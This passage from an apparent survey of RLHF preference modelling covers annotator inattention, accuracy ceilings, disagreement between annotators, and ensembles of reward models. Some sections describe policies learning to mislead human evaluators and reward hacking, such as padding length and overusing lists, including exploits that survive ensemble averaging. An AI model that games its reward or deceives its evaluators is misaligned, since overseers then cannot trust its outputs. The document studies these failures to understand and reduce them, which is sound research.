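A developer who knows what evaluators believe can correct some of the error. In the example, the developer would know that −0.5 is the average of two outcomes' values, weighted 90% and 10%. But values of 0 and −5 give that average, as do −0.5 and −0.5. Comparisons that show the two outcomes separately could distinguish these possibilities. Lang and colleagues prove that correcting for evaluators' beliefs sometimes recovers everything about people's values except the zero point, and sometimes leaves enough ambiguity to allow an arbitrarily bad policy.

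### When attention is limited

Annotators can also miss a difference that is in plain view. In July 2026, Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adapted an idea from economics called rational inattention, which treats attention as a scarce resource that people spend where it seems worth the effort. In Xing's model, the log-odds that an annotator prefers A to B are

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta + \beta\,(v_A - v_B)$$

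Here $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the values the annotator would give the responses after considering all the relevant evidence. The attention multiplier $\beta$, which is never negative, sets how strongly the difference between these values affects the choice. The default $\eta$ is a pull towards one response for other reasons, such as its position on the screen or its format. Both $\beta$ and $\eta$ can differ from pair to pair.

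The model separates two situations that Bradley-Terry training treats as the same. If two responses differ in value by 0.2 and $\beta$ is 1, annotators choose the better one 55% of the time. They also do so 55% of the time if the responses differ by 2 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The responses are nearly equal in the first case, while in the second one is much better but few people notice, which could happen if the worse response is fluent but contains a subtle, dangerous error.

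A single score can represent these choices exactly if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. This holds in two simple cases:

- **Equal attention and no defaults.** Each score is $\beta$ times the response's value, so the order is right.
- **Equal attention and a default attached to each response.** If annotators like familiar formats, every response with such a format gets a fixed bonus. The scores fit the choices perfectly but can put a worse response first.

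A good fit doesn't prove that the scores measure value. If attention differs between pairs, the log-odds usually don't add up to zero, and no set of scores fits. In Xing's example, A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, with no defaults.

| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Log-odds | Annotators who prefer the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
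| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. But if the data contain equal numbers of each pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when B scores 1.11, A scores 0.98 and C scores 0. The model ranks B first because B's average win rate is 64% and A's is only 60%. B wins more often because its advantage over C is easy to see, while A's advantages are easy to miss.

Counting only the majority verdict on each pair would put A first, so a different method can fix this example. Defaults are harder to deal with because, as Xing proves, any values can explain the observed choices if each pair can have its own default. For example, A's 60% win rate over B would also fit if B were better by 1, attention were 1 and annotators had a default of 1.4 in A's favour. Neither a larger network nor more comparisons could rule this out.

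The proof lets defaults vary more freely than they probably do in practice. If defaults depended only on length and layout, for instance, a developer could estimate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming that people use their limited mental resources sensibly, so a choice made after long thought is better evidence of what they value. These are good objections to the conclusion that the errors can't be corrected. But such assumptions need support from something other than the choices themselves, and a wrong one would introduce new errors.

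Xing's information-theoretic limit concerns the number of judgements a developer needs. Suppose there are no defaults, the developer knows $\beta$, and the only question is whether A is better than B by $\delta$ or worse by $\delta$. To keep the probability of a wrong answer at or below $\alpha$, the number of judgements $n$ must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

For a difference of 1 and a 5% chance of error, the developer needs at least 4 judgements if $\beta$ is 1 and at least 324 if $\beta$ is 0.1. If $\beta$ is 0, no number is enough. A second theorem extends this to choosing between many possible sets of values, and it applies to every method of analysis, including those that choose each comparison based on earlier answers. This limit mostly affects how many judgements are needed, because enough of them will eventually settle the question as long as attention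 isn't zero. A default, however, can mislead the developer no matter how many judgements they collect.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in real preference data. Xing analysed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the log-odds pattern unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone. The difference was statistically significant, but using scores lost only about 0.001 bits per vote after correcting for noise. Xing acknowledges that pooling different prompts and voters can also produce such cycles, so the result doesn't show that inattention caused them.

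More direct evidence comes from a perception experiment that Xing reanalysed, in which 25 people repeatedly chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in closeness affected some participants' choices up to six times as strongly as others'. The odds of choosing a bar rose almost as much when people looked at it for a second longer than the other as when it was a full step closer to the target. But people may also look longer at the option they are already about to choose.

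### Training for approval

Training a policy to score highly should make human errors more harmful, because the policy can learn to produce whatever people wrongly approve of. Wen and colleagues tested this with human evaluators, who had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After reinforcement learning, the policy's work was approved 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was barely more correct. For the texts, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41–47% to 65–70%, depending on the preference model. For the programs, where the policy was rewarded for passing two simple tests and no preference model was used, the share rose from 30% to 48%. Policies trained directly on correctness misled people far less often.

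These figures are now weak evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The theory behind that incentive is sound, but this experiment can't show how strongly it affects models in ordinary training.

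### Whether preferences are the right target

Some critics doubt that preferences are the right thing to model, even if annotators could report them accurately. Lambert said in his Latent Space interview that the term "preference model" annoys him because "there's no inductive bias of what a preference is". An inductive bias is an assumption built into a model that guides what it learns. He contrasted preference models with models that predict a robot's movements, which engineers can hope will mirror the physical world. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes something about how values lead to choices, but it doesn't specify what people value or why.

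On Interconnects, he wrote that there is no guarantee that preference models "even remotely match our actual preferences". He argued that developers judge a preference model by whether it produces a good chatbot, not by whether it describes people accurately. His argument shows a lack of evidence that the models match people's preferences, but it is not evidence that they don't.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick trace the problem to assumptions that engineers inherited from economics and control theory: people have preferences, researchers can measure them, and a higher score means better behaviour. Part of the justification is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of the 1940s, which proves that numbers can represent someone's preferences between uncertain outcomes if those preferences obey certain rules of consistency. The theorem doesn't show that real people obey these rules, or that their preferences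 stay the same from day to day.

The three authors also follow the economist Amartya Sen in distinguishing what a person chooses from what they judge to be better. This gap is wider for paid annotators, whose choices may reflect the company's instructions, their own values or both. This history shows which assumptions need testing, but an assumption that is only roughly true can still be useful.

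Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target of AI alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or beauty. A preference records only which option the person chose, so a model that learns it without the reasons may extend it to new situations in ways the person would reject.

Some options may also be impossible to rank. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may find neither option better, yet not consider them equally good. A labelling interface that requires a choice would record a preference anyway. Preferences also change over time, and an AI system that tries to satisfy a person's current ones may end up manipulating them.

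They propose instead that each AI system be aligned with norms that suit its social role, such as the role of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system agree on those norms. They accept scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or solving mathematics homework, where people can readily weigh one consideration against another, and they recognise that annotators mostly make such narrow judgements. Their objection therefore applies more to an assistant that acts for someone over many years than to a preference model that ranks solutions to a problem.

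Developers who adopted this alternative would still need people to say what the norms are and whether a response meets them. Inattention, framing and missing information can distort those judgements too.

### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues apply their two labels, tractable (within RLHF) and fundamental, to the problems with human judgement as follows.

| Problem | Label | Reason |
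|---|---|---|
| Annotators make mistakes through lack of time, attention or care | Tractable | Developers can improve working conditions and quality checks |
| Annotators cannot see everything relevant | Tractable | Developers can show them everything the policy sees |
| People cannot judge difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Human intelligence is limited |
| Policies can mislead people | Fundamental | People will always make some errors that a policy can exploit |

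The boundary is less clear than it looks in the table. Casper and colleagues call the first problem a marginal case, because nobody can eliminate human mistakes. They also say that an annotator who can see everything but lacks the time to study it is in much the same position as one who can't see it. The crucial error may be on the thousandth line of a log. Showing annotators the whole log removes the second problem but may only replace it with the first or the third.

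In the Interconnects post *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, Lambert objected to the labels. He called it bold to label problems this way, given how fast machine learning was changing in 2023, and wrote that many of the labels seemed technically backwards. He also thought the paper mostly described problems with the methods of the time. He didn't say which labels he would swap, so his objection is hard to judge.

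### Improving the judgements

Those who give practical replies accept that ordinary choices aren't enough and try to collect better information, for example by improving the labelling interface. Skywork found that annotators gave much more useful labels when they had search engines and other tools, which is good evidence that working conditions matter and that some errors can be corrected.

Xing also suggests recording how long each decision takes. In the experiment with tilted bars, the choices showed which bar was closer to the target but almost nothing about how much closer. Decision times gave some indication, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 for the largest differences. Recording them might help developers tell a near-tie from a large difference that annotators struggled to judge. It would help less with a hidden flaw, because an annotator who never notices the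 flaw has no reason to hesitate.

Another reply is to give annotators AI assistance. Interconnects reports that John Schulman of OpenAI recommended this in a 2023 talk to improve the quality and speed of labelling. An assistant could point out an error that an annotator would otherwise miss. But if developers trained the assistant on human approval too, it may have the same blind spots. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such assistance hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

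Developers can also write down what they want. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model judges responses against a list of written principles. People can debate a principle for weeks instead of comparing two responses in a minute, which should reduce the influence of length, layout and haste. Lambert cautioned in his Latent Space interview that a model trained on a constitution learns to prioritise its principles but doesn't necessarily believe them.

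Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubted that language models could apply principles reliably to subtle moral questions, and suggested supporting them with formal systems of reasoning. The studies they cite tested models from 2024 or earlier, so today's models may do much better. Someone still has to check whether the AI judge has interpreted the principles correctly, and this often matters most in the cases people find hardest to judge.

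## How much of the missing accuracy any model could recover

Outside mathematics, most preference models agree with annotators on 65 to 75% of comparisons. Better data and methods may not recover all of the rest, because annotators disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. Researchers can estimate how much is unrecoverable by calculating a ceiling, the highest agreement any model could reach on a given test.

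### Computing a ceiling

Let $p_i$ be the share of annotators who would prefer the first response in pair $i$. A model that must name one response does best by naming the majority's choice. It then agrees with a randomly chosen annotator with probability $p_i$ or $1-p_i$, whichever is larger. The ceiling is the average over all $n$ pairs:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(p_i,\; 1-p_i)$$

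Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed this calculation for any task with two possible answers. It needs only the annotators' votes, not a trained model.

Suppose annotators split 50/50 on a third of the pairs, 70/30 on another third and 95/5 on the rest. Even a perfect model, which picks the majority's choice wherever there is one, would have an accuracy of only about 72%, the average of 50, 70 and 95.

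The ceiling also depends on how developers build the test. A majority vote of several annotators is less random than one person's choice, and removing close pairs leaves the easier ones. The table shows the ceiling for the same three groups of pairs under different rules for building the test.

| Annotators behind each test label | All pairs | Without the 50/50 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 82.5% |
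| 3 | 75.9% | 88.8% |
| 5 | 77.9% | 91.8% |
| Unlimited | 83.3% | 100% |

A model can come close to the ceiling without learning much. If it gets the 95/5 pairs right but guesses on the 70/30 pairs, it agrees with single labels 65% of the time. That is nine tenths of the ceiling, even though the model has learned nothing about half of the pairs with a clear majority. Agreement also ignores confidence. A model that gives every majority choice a probability of 99% scores as well as one that correctly predicts probabilities of 50%, 70% and 95%, although its score gaps are far too wide. The calculation also treats the majority's choice as the right answer, even where annotators share a bias.

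In practice, researchers have to estimate $p_i$ from a few votes, which makes the estimated ceiling too high. If five annotators vote by tossing coins, the larger side gets 3.4 of the five votes on average. The formula then gives a ceiling of 69%, although no model could do better than 50%. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the average error is always in this direction. The error shrinks as the number of votes grows, but only slowly for pairs near 50/50. With 100 coin-tossing annotators, the estimate would still be 54% on average.

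*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) deals with this by splitting each item's annotators into two groups. The method builds a perfect predictor from one group's votes and scores it on the other's, so a majority that arose by chance doesn't raise the score. With small groups, the estimate tends to be too low instead, because the first group's majority may be the wrong one. The two estimates together give a range.

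The votes must also come from the same kind of annotators as the test labels, working under the same conditions. Ushio and colleagues describe an image classifier that beat its estimated ceiling. That estimate used votes from people who had seen shrunken images, while the test labels effectively came from full-size ones. For the same reason, hurried annotators' votes can't be used to estimate a ceiling for labels from people who look things up.

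### Agreement between annotators

Published papers more often report the rate at which two annotators agree. This rate is usually below the ceiling because both annotators' choices vary, while a perfect model always picks the majority's choice. In the example with three groups, two annotators agree on 66% of pairs, and the ceiling is 72%. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) finds the same relationship for essay marks and predicts that the gap will widen as markers become less reliable.

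If two annotators agree on a share $a$ of the pairs, and their votes are independent, the ceiling lies between

$$a \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling on any model's accuracy between 73% and 84%. The ceiling is 73% if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others, and 84% if every pair is equally contested. The preference model agreed with new annotators on 69.6% of comparisons, about 30 points short of perfect accuracy. Disagreement among annotators accounts for 16 to 27 of those points, and a better model could have recovered the remaining 3 to 14.

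The evidence from Llama 2 is less direct, because the preference model's near-chance agreement with the human labels on the closest pairs could mean either that the labels were almost random or that the model missed subtle differences.

Any model's accuracy also shows that the ceiling is at least that high. Skywork's experimental model beat the best earlier open models by more than 15 points at predicting Chatbot Arena users' choices. Unless test comparisons leaked into the training data, at least that much of the earlier models' missing accuracy was recoverable, so noisy labels alone can't explain why WorldPM's results on such users' choices stayed flat.

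Newer datasets usually have several annotators per pair, and their agreement is measured by a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements most. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref, in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and Nvidia's HelpSteer2. These included votes on pairs that the published versions leave out. The table compares the results in *Diverging Preferences* with those Nvidia reports.

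| Dataset | Judgements compared | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Preferences, unfiltered | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | Preferences implied by ratings, unfiltered | 0.39 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness ratings before quality checks | 0.47 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness ratings after quality checks | 0.71 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Preferences, filtered | 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Preferences, filtered | 0.89 |

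The rows measure slightly different things, but the unfiltered votes agree far less than the filtered ones. *HelpSteer2* (2024) credits the rise from 0.47 to 0.71 to quality checks in which at least two people reviewed each annotation. Such checks correct mistakes, but they may also push annotators towards the reviewers' taste. For the last two rows, Nvidia also filtered out outlying judgements and disputed pairs, so a ceiling calculated from them would be too high for ordinary comparisons.

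The same filter limits an audit of HelpSteer3 from September 2026. Khorasani and colleagues tested whether strong preferences predict another annotator's choice better than weak ones. They held back one vote at a time and kept only the cases where the remaining annotators all preferred the same response. The held-back annotator agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when the others' average preference was weak and 100% of the time when it was stronger, a difference of only 3.65 points.

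Nvidia's filter appears to guarantee the 100% figure. Annotators mark their preference from −3 to 3, with no zero, and Wang and colleagues dropped a pair if its three closest marks were more than 2 points apart. If one annotator marks 2, anyone who prefers the other response is at least 3 points away, so the pair is dropped. A lone dissenter can remain in the data only when both of the others marked 1. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how informative the strength of a preference would be in unfiltered data.

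Agreement figures also depend on how ties are treated. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing AI-generated research ideas gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons and picked opposite winners on 10%. In the other 46%, one of them called a tie. Scales with an even number of steps rule out ties, as Lambert notes, so such verdicts become noise that no model can predict.

### A panel of designers

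*TASTE*, a graphic design dataset (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), shows how easily an accuracy ceiling can mislead. Two panels of five professional designers judged images on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts per criterion. For each prompt, the designers compared every pair of images from four generators. They were unanimous on 17% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36% and 3–2 on 47%.

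The paper gives two upper limits on a model's accuracy. On average, a designer agrees with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. A model that matched every 5–0 and 4–1 majority and guessed on the 3–2 splits would score 76.7%.

Both figures are less informative than they look, because five people choosing at random would score 69% on either measure. The paper describes the 74.1% as one designer's agreement with the majority of the other four, but its formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority. Without that vote, and with ties counted as half, the figure falls to about 60%. Any two designers agree on about 58% of pairs.

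The vote splits allow a better estimate because they show both how contested the pairs are on average and how much this varies from pair to pair. If the designers voted independently, a perfect model would match the majority of five on 70% to 81% of pairs and a single new designer on 63% to 69%. Much of the disagreement would therefore remain with any model.

Existing models were well below even the lower limit. The best of nine ready-made systems matched the majority on 54.3% of pairs. A small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the dataset reached 61.1%, which is about how well one designer predicts the others. A better model could still gain at least 9 points.

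### Agreement with oneself

A person's inconsistency would limit the accuracy of even a perfect model of their tastes. Researchers rarely measure this inconsistency because doing so means showing people the same pair twice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how consistently people judge answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. In each pair, only one answer drew on stored facts about the person. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 74% for preferences they had first called strong and 59% for slight ones.

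Participants made the same choice both times in 68% of cases. If the two choices were independent, a perfect model of each person would be right between 68% and 80% of the time. The sample is small, so the true rate of repeated choices could easily be ten points higher or lower, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. The other 32% of cases may not all be reversals, because a switch to "about the same" also counted as a change.

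On the strong preferences, ready-made Skywork preference models averaged 58.8% accuracy, even with the person's stored facts in the prompt. A simple model that weighed 12 features, such as how relevant the stored facts were, reached 72.8% on people it hadn't been trained on. Most of the gap between these scores was therefore due to failures of the Skywork models, whose training data probably didn't cover this kind of comparison.

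In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some of the images again after six months. The weighted kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.54, and most of the changes were to a neighbouring score.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the PRISM conversations for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54.

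The researchers interpret these two cases differently. A greeting gives people almost nothing to prefer, so the scores carry no information about values. The answer about West could seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have noticed a different side each time. Of the 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges, the researchers sort 25 into the first category and 14 into the second. They attribute only four to problems such as careless reading. They based these labels on their own reading of the content, since nobody asked the annotators why their scores changed.

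### Telling carelessness from disagreement

Suppose 60% of votes on a pair go to response A. This could happen because 60% of people always prefer A and the rest never do, or because everyone picks A 60% of the time. A model that knows who is choosing could be right every time in the first case, but no more than 60% of the time in the second. One vote per person can't distinguish the two cases. A second vote can, because everyone would repeat their choice in the first case and only 52% would in the second.

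Repeated votes aren't a perfect test. People may remember what they chose, which makes them look more consistent than they are. A careless habit, such as always picking the longer response, also produces the same vote each time and would look like a real preference.

Without repeated votes, researchers have to make an assumption about how much of the missing accuracy a model could recover. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on travel plans, assumes that every comparison has one correct verdict and that annotators make random errors. Two annotators agreed 71.7% of the time, which under this assumption makes each of them right 83.9% of the time. Correcting for annotator error in the same way raises a model's agreement from 60.3% to 68.9%. The assumption also correctly predicts how often all three annotators agree, at about 59%. But people with lasting differences in taste could produce the same pattern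 of votes, and then there would be no single correct verdict for the model to match.

Attention checks catch the worst carelessness. *Play Favorites* (2025) mixed in deliberately damaged responses, removed annotators who repeatedly failed to notice them, and had other annotators redo the removed annotators' ratings. The remaining annotators matched a more expert team on 91% of ratings on average. Because such checks use obvious flaws, they can't show whether someone reads closely enough to judge a subtle difference.

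The way annotators read may help explain why they disagree. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the responses they were comparing. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read the text, while those who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed more often. Going back and forth looks more like a sign of a hard choice than of carelessness, so discarding every disputed label would also discard careful work.

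Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in the responses themselves. Annotators disagreed, beyond ties and slight preferences, on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers examined samples of these pairs by hand. The table shows how often they found the most common causes, and a pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
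| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. The table supports this only in part. Disputed pairs often differ in length or format, but a tired annotator may also choose by length. The researchers labelled the causes of disagreement independently and agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.6). No annotator judged a pair twice, so the data don't show how consistent each annotator was.

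Their tests of preference models are more conclusive. Standard models correctly predicted 64% to 68% of individual votes, but the gap between their scores for two responses identified disputed pairs no better than chance. A model trained to predict a mean and a spread for each response was about as accurate, at 66% and 68%, and somewhat better at identifying disputed pairs. A model can therefore learn something useful about where people differ without predicting their votes more accurately.

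Zhu and colleagues tried to separate noise from opposing camps by counting cycles in the designers' majority votes. Random voting would produce a cycle for 21% of prompts. The rates for all nine criteria were lower, four of them significantly, and they concluded that there were no camps. But opposing camps don't have to produce cycles. If three designers share one ranking and two share the opposite one, the majority always follows the three. A better clue is that in one panel, the two designers who disagreed most included the same person for each of the five criteria. This suggests that this designer consistently differed from the others, though the difference could be in taste or in how carefully they judged.

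Developers who remove inconsistent annotators should check whether doing so also shifts the overall ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues studied 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts were. The less consistent half gave scores 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Removing harmless noise would have left the average roughly unchanged. The researchers haven't tested whether the filtered labels train a better preference model.

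### Data that would settle the question

A dataset that could settle this question would need many votes on each pair, to show how contested it is, and repeated votes from the same people, to separate noise from lasting differences. It would also need to record who cast each vote, allow ties and keep disputed pairs. Developers could then measure how often a preference model matches clear majorities, how well its probabilities fit the vote shares, and how much accuracy a model fitted to each person could add.

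*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) comes closest on the number of votes per pair. All 100 of its annotators said which answer they preferred in the same 400 pairs. But each pair contains an AI-written answer and a real one from an online platform, so choosing between them may be easier or harder than choosing between two AI responses. Each annotator also judged each pair only once.

The cost is not prohibitive. If 100 people each judged 400 pairs, they would produce 40,000 preferences, about a third of the number in HelpSteer3. Asking each of them to repeat 50 pairs a few weeks later would add 5,000. Access to data may be the greater obstacle. Lambert writes that no open model has yet been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The companies with the most annotators may already be able to calculate their own accuracy ceilings, but outsiders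 can't check them.

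## Whether separately trained models share their mistakes

Noise in people's choices limits how often a preference model can match them, but preference models also make mistakes of their own. An ensemble can remove these mistakes only if its members make different ones. Coste and colleagues' ensembles prevented most overoptimization, but their labels came from a simulated judge, and results with real human preferences are less encouraging.

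### Equal in tests, different in use

*Helping or Herding?*, from Google, tested what makes preference models differ. A preference model is pretrained on a large body of text, then fine-tuned on human comparisons. The researchers pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes. The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values and the sample of text each copy read. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with new seeds, which gave 25 preference models of each size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding helpful conversations, and summarising news articles accurately. For the news task, the models learned from labels for whether one text follows from another, instead of from comparisons.

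The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data. The largest ones, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they had the same pretraining and 26% of the time if they didn't.

Models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate the same summaries. On average, a model scored its chosen summary 2.21 points above a typical one. The difference was 1.96 points when other models with the same pretraining scored the summaries, and 1.68 when models with different pretraining did. If 1.68 is closest to the truth, about a quarter of the apparent improvement was a mistake, and the scores from models with the same pretraining revealed less than half of it.

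The researchers then built two kinds of five-member ensemble, fine-tuning ensembles, whose members share the same pretraining, and pretraining ensembles, whose members were each pretrained separately. Both kinds average their members' scores. The table shows how often the response chosen by best-of-N beat one from the starting policy, as judged by a larger preference model, with N = 64 for summaries and 32 for conversation.

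| Task | Size of each model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Conversation | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Conversation | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Conversation | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

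Separate pretraining helped at every model size, but so did using a larger model. On summaries, five separately pretrained models with 770 million parameters each did about as well as a single model with 3 billion, which is fewer than the five have combined.

The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles and could have shared some of their mistakes, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons. Both kinds of ensemble did better than single models in PaLM 2's judgments, but there was no significant difference between the two kinds in best-of-N on conversation. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization than the first judge's did.

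Neither kind of ensemble eliminated overoptimization. With the smallest models on the conversation task, the researchers lowered the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025, which let the policy move further from its starting point. The first judge's average score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for policies trained against a single model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with a fine-tuning ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with a pretraining ensemble.

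### Exploits that survive averaging

The researchers also found five behaviours that policies learned during reinforcement learning, all of which persisted in policies trained against a pretraining ensemble.

| Task | Change in the policy's responses | Pattern in the human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Lists rose to about 50% of responses | Lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses |
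| Reddit summaries | Length doubled, as did the longest passage copied from the post | Annotators slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying |
| News summaries | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers | No comparisons used |

The habits probably have different causes. For Reddit summaries, training greatly exaggerated a slight preference in the data. For news, a short summary without numbers makes fewer claims that could be wrong, so almost any model that checks accuracy will reward it. Ensembles helped little on this task, regardless of which seeds differed between members. The lists are harder to explain, because annotators showed no preference for them. Policies trained against three of the five members developed the habit, and so did the policy trained against their average.

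Disagreement between the members gives little warning of such exploits. *Helping or Herding?* explains that ensembles estimate uncertainty well when two responses are hard to rank, but underestimate it for responses far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suppose five models have learned to add between 0.010 and 0.014 points for each extra word. The average bonus is 0.24 points for 20 extra words and 4.8 points for 400. The smallest bonus for 400 extra words is still 4.0 points, so using the lowest of the five scores would still reward padding.

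### How much a correlated ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed how shared errors limit an ensemble. Model $j$'s error on a response, $e_j$, is the model's score minus the response's true quality. The ensemble has $J$ models, each with an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical.

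The ensemble's error $\bar e$ is the sum of the models' errors divided by $J$. The variance of that sum has $J$ terms of $\sigma^2$, one for each model, and $J(J-1)$ terms that average $\rho\sigma^2$, one for each ordered pair of models. Dividing by $J^2$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Independent models would have a variance of $\sigma^2/J$. The ensemble is therefore worth

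$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. As $J$ grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$ and never exceeds it. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for people sampled in clusters, such as members of one household.

With five models and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent models is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1.67.

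| Correlation of errors | 2 models | 5 models | 10 models | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Lowering the correlation between models' errors can help an ensemble more than adding models. Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces error more than averaging any number of models whose errors have a correlation of 0.4.

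In the earlier example of 16 equally good responses, a single model overrated its top choice by 1.8 points on average, and four independent models reduced this to 0.9. If the four models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the overestimate falls only to 1.5.

### What the scores cannot reveal

Each model's error can be split into a part $c$ that all the models share and a part $u_j$ of its own. If these parts are independent and every $u_j$ has the same variance, then

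$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Disagreement, measured as the variance of the models' scores for one response, has an expected value of

$$\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

The shared part has disappeared, because it moves every score by the same amount. Disagreement can therefore be low where the risk is high, as in this example with four models:

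| Ensemble | Variance of shared part | Variance of each model's own part | Expected disagreement | Variance of the ensemble's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

The second ensemble disagrees a tenth as much as the first, but its error has about twice the variance.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation on the scores can solve this problem. If three models score a response at 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9, its true quality may be 3, with tiny errors, or 1, with every model overrating it by about 2 points. In general, adding some amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged, so nothing computed from them can distinguish the two cases. A developer needs outside evidence or an assumption about the form of the errors.

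The paper also calculates how much damage a search can do. Let $v$ be the variance of the ensemble's error, and suppose that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with that variance. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of $K$ responses, the expected overestimate is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

apart from any constant that the ensemble adds to every response to the prompt. The expected loss of quality, compared with the best of the $K$ responses, is at most twice this amount.

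If five models each have a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.6, $v$ is 0.68. The limit on the overestimate is then 1.9 points for 16 responses and 3.1 for 1,000. For five independent models, the limits are 1.1 and 1.7. Squaring the number of responses raises the limit by only 41%.

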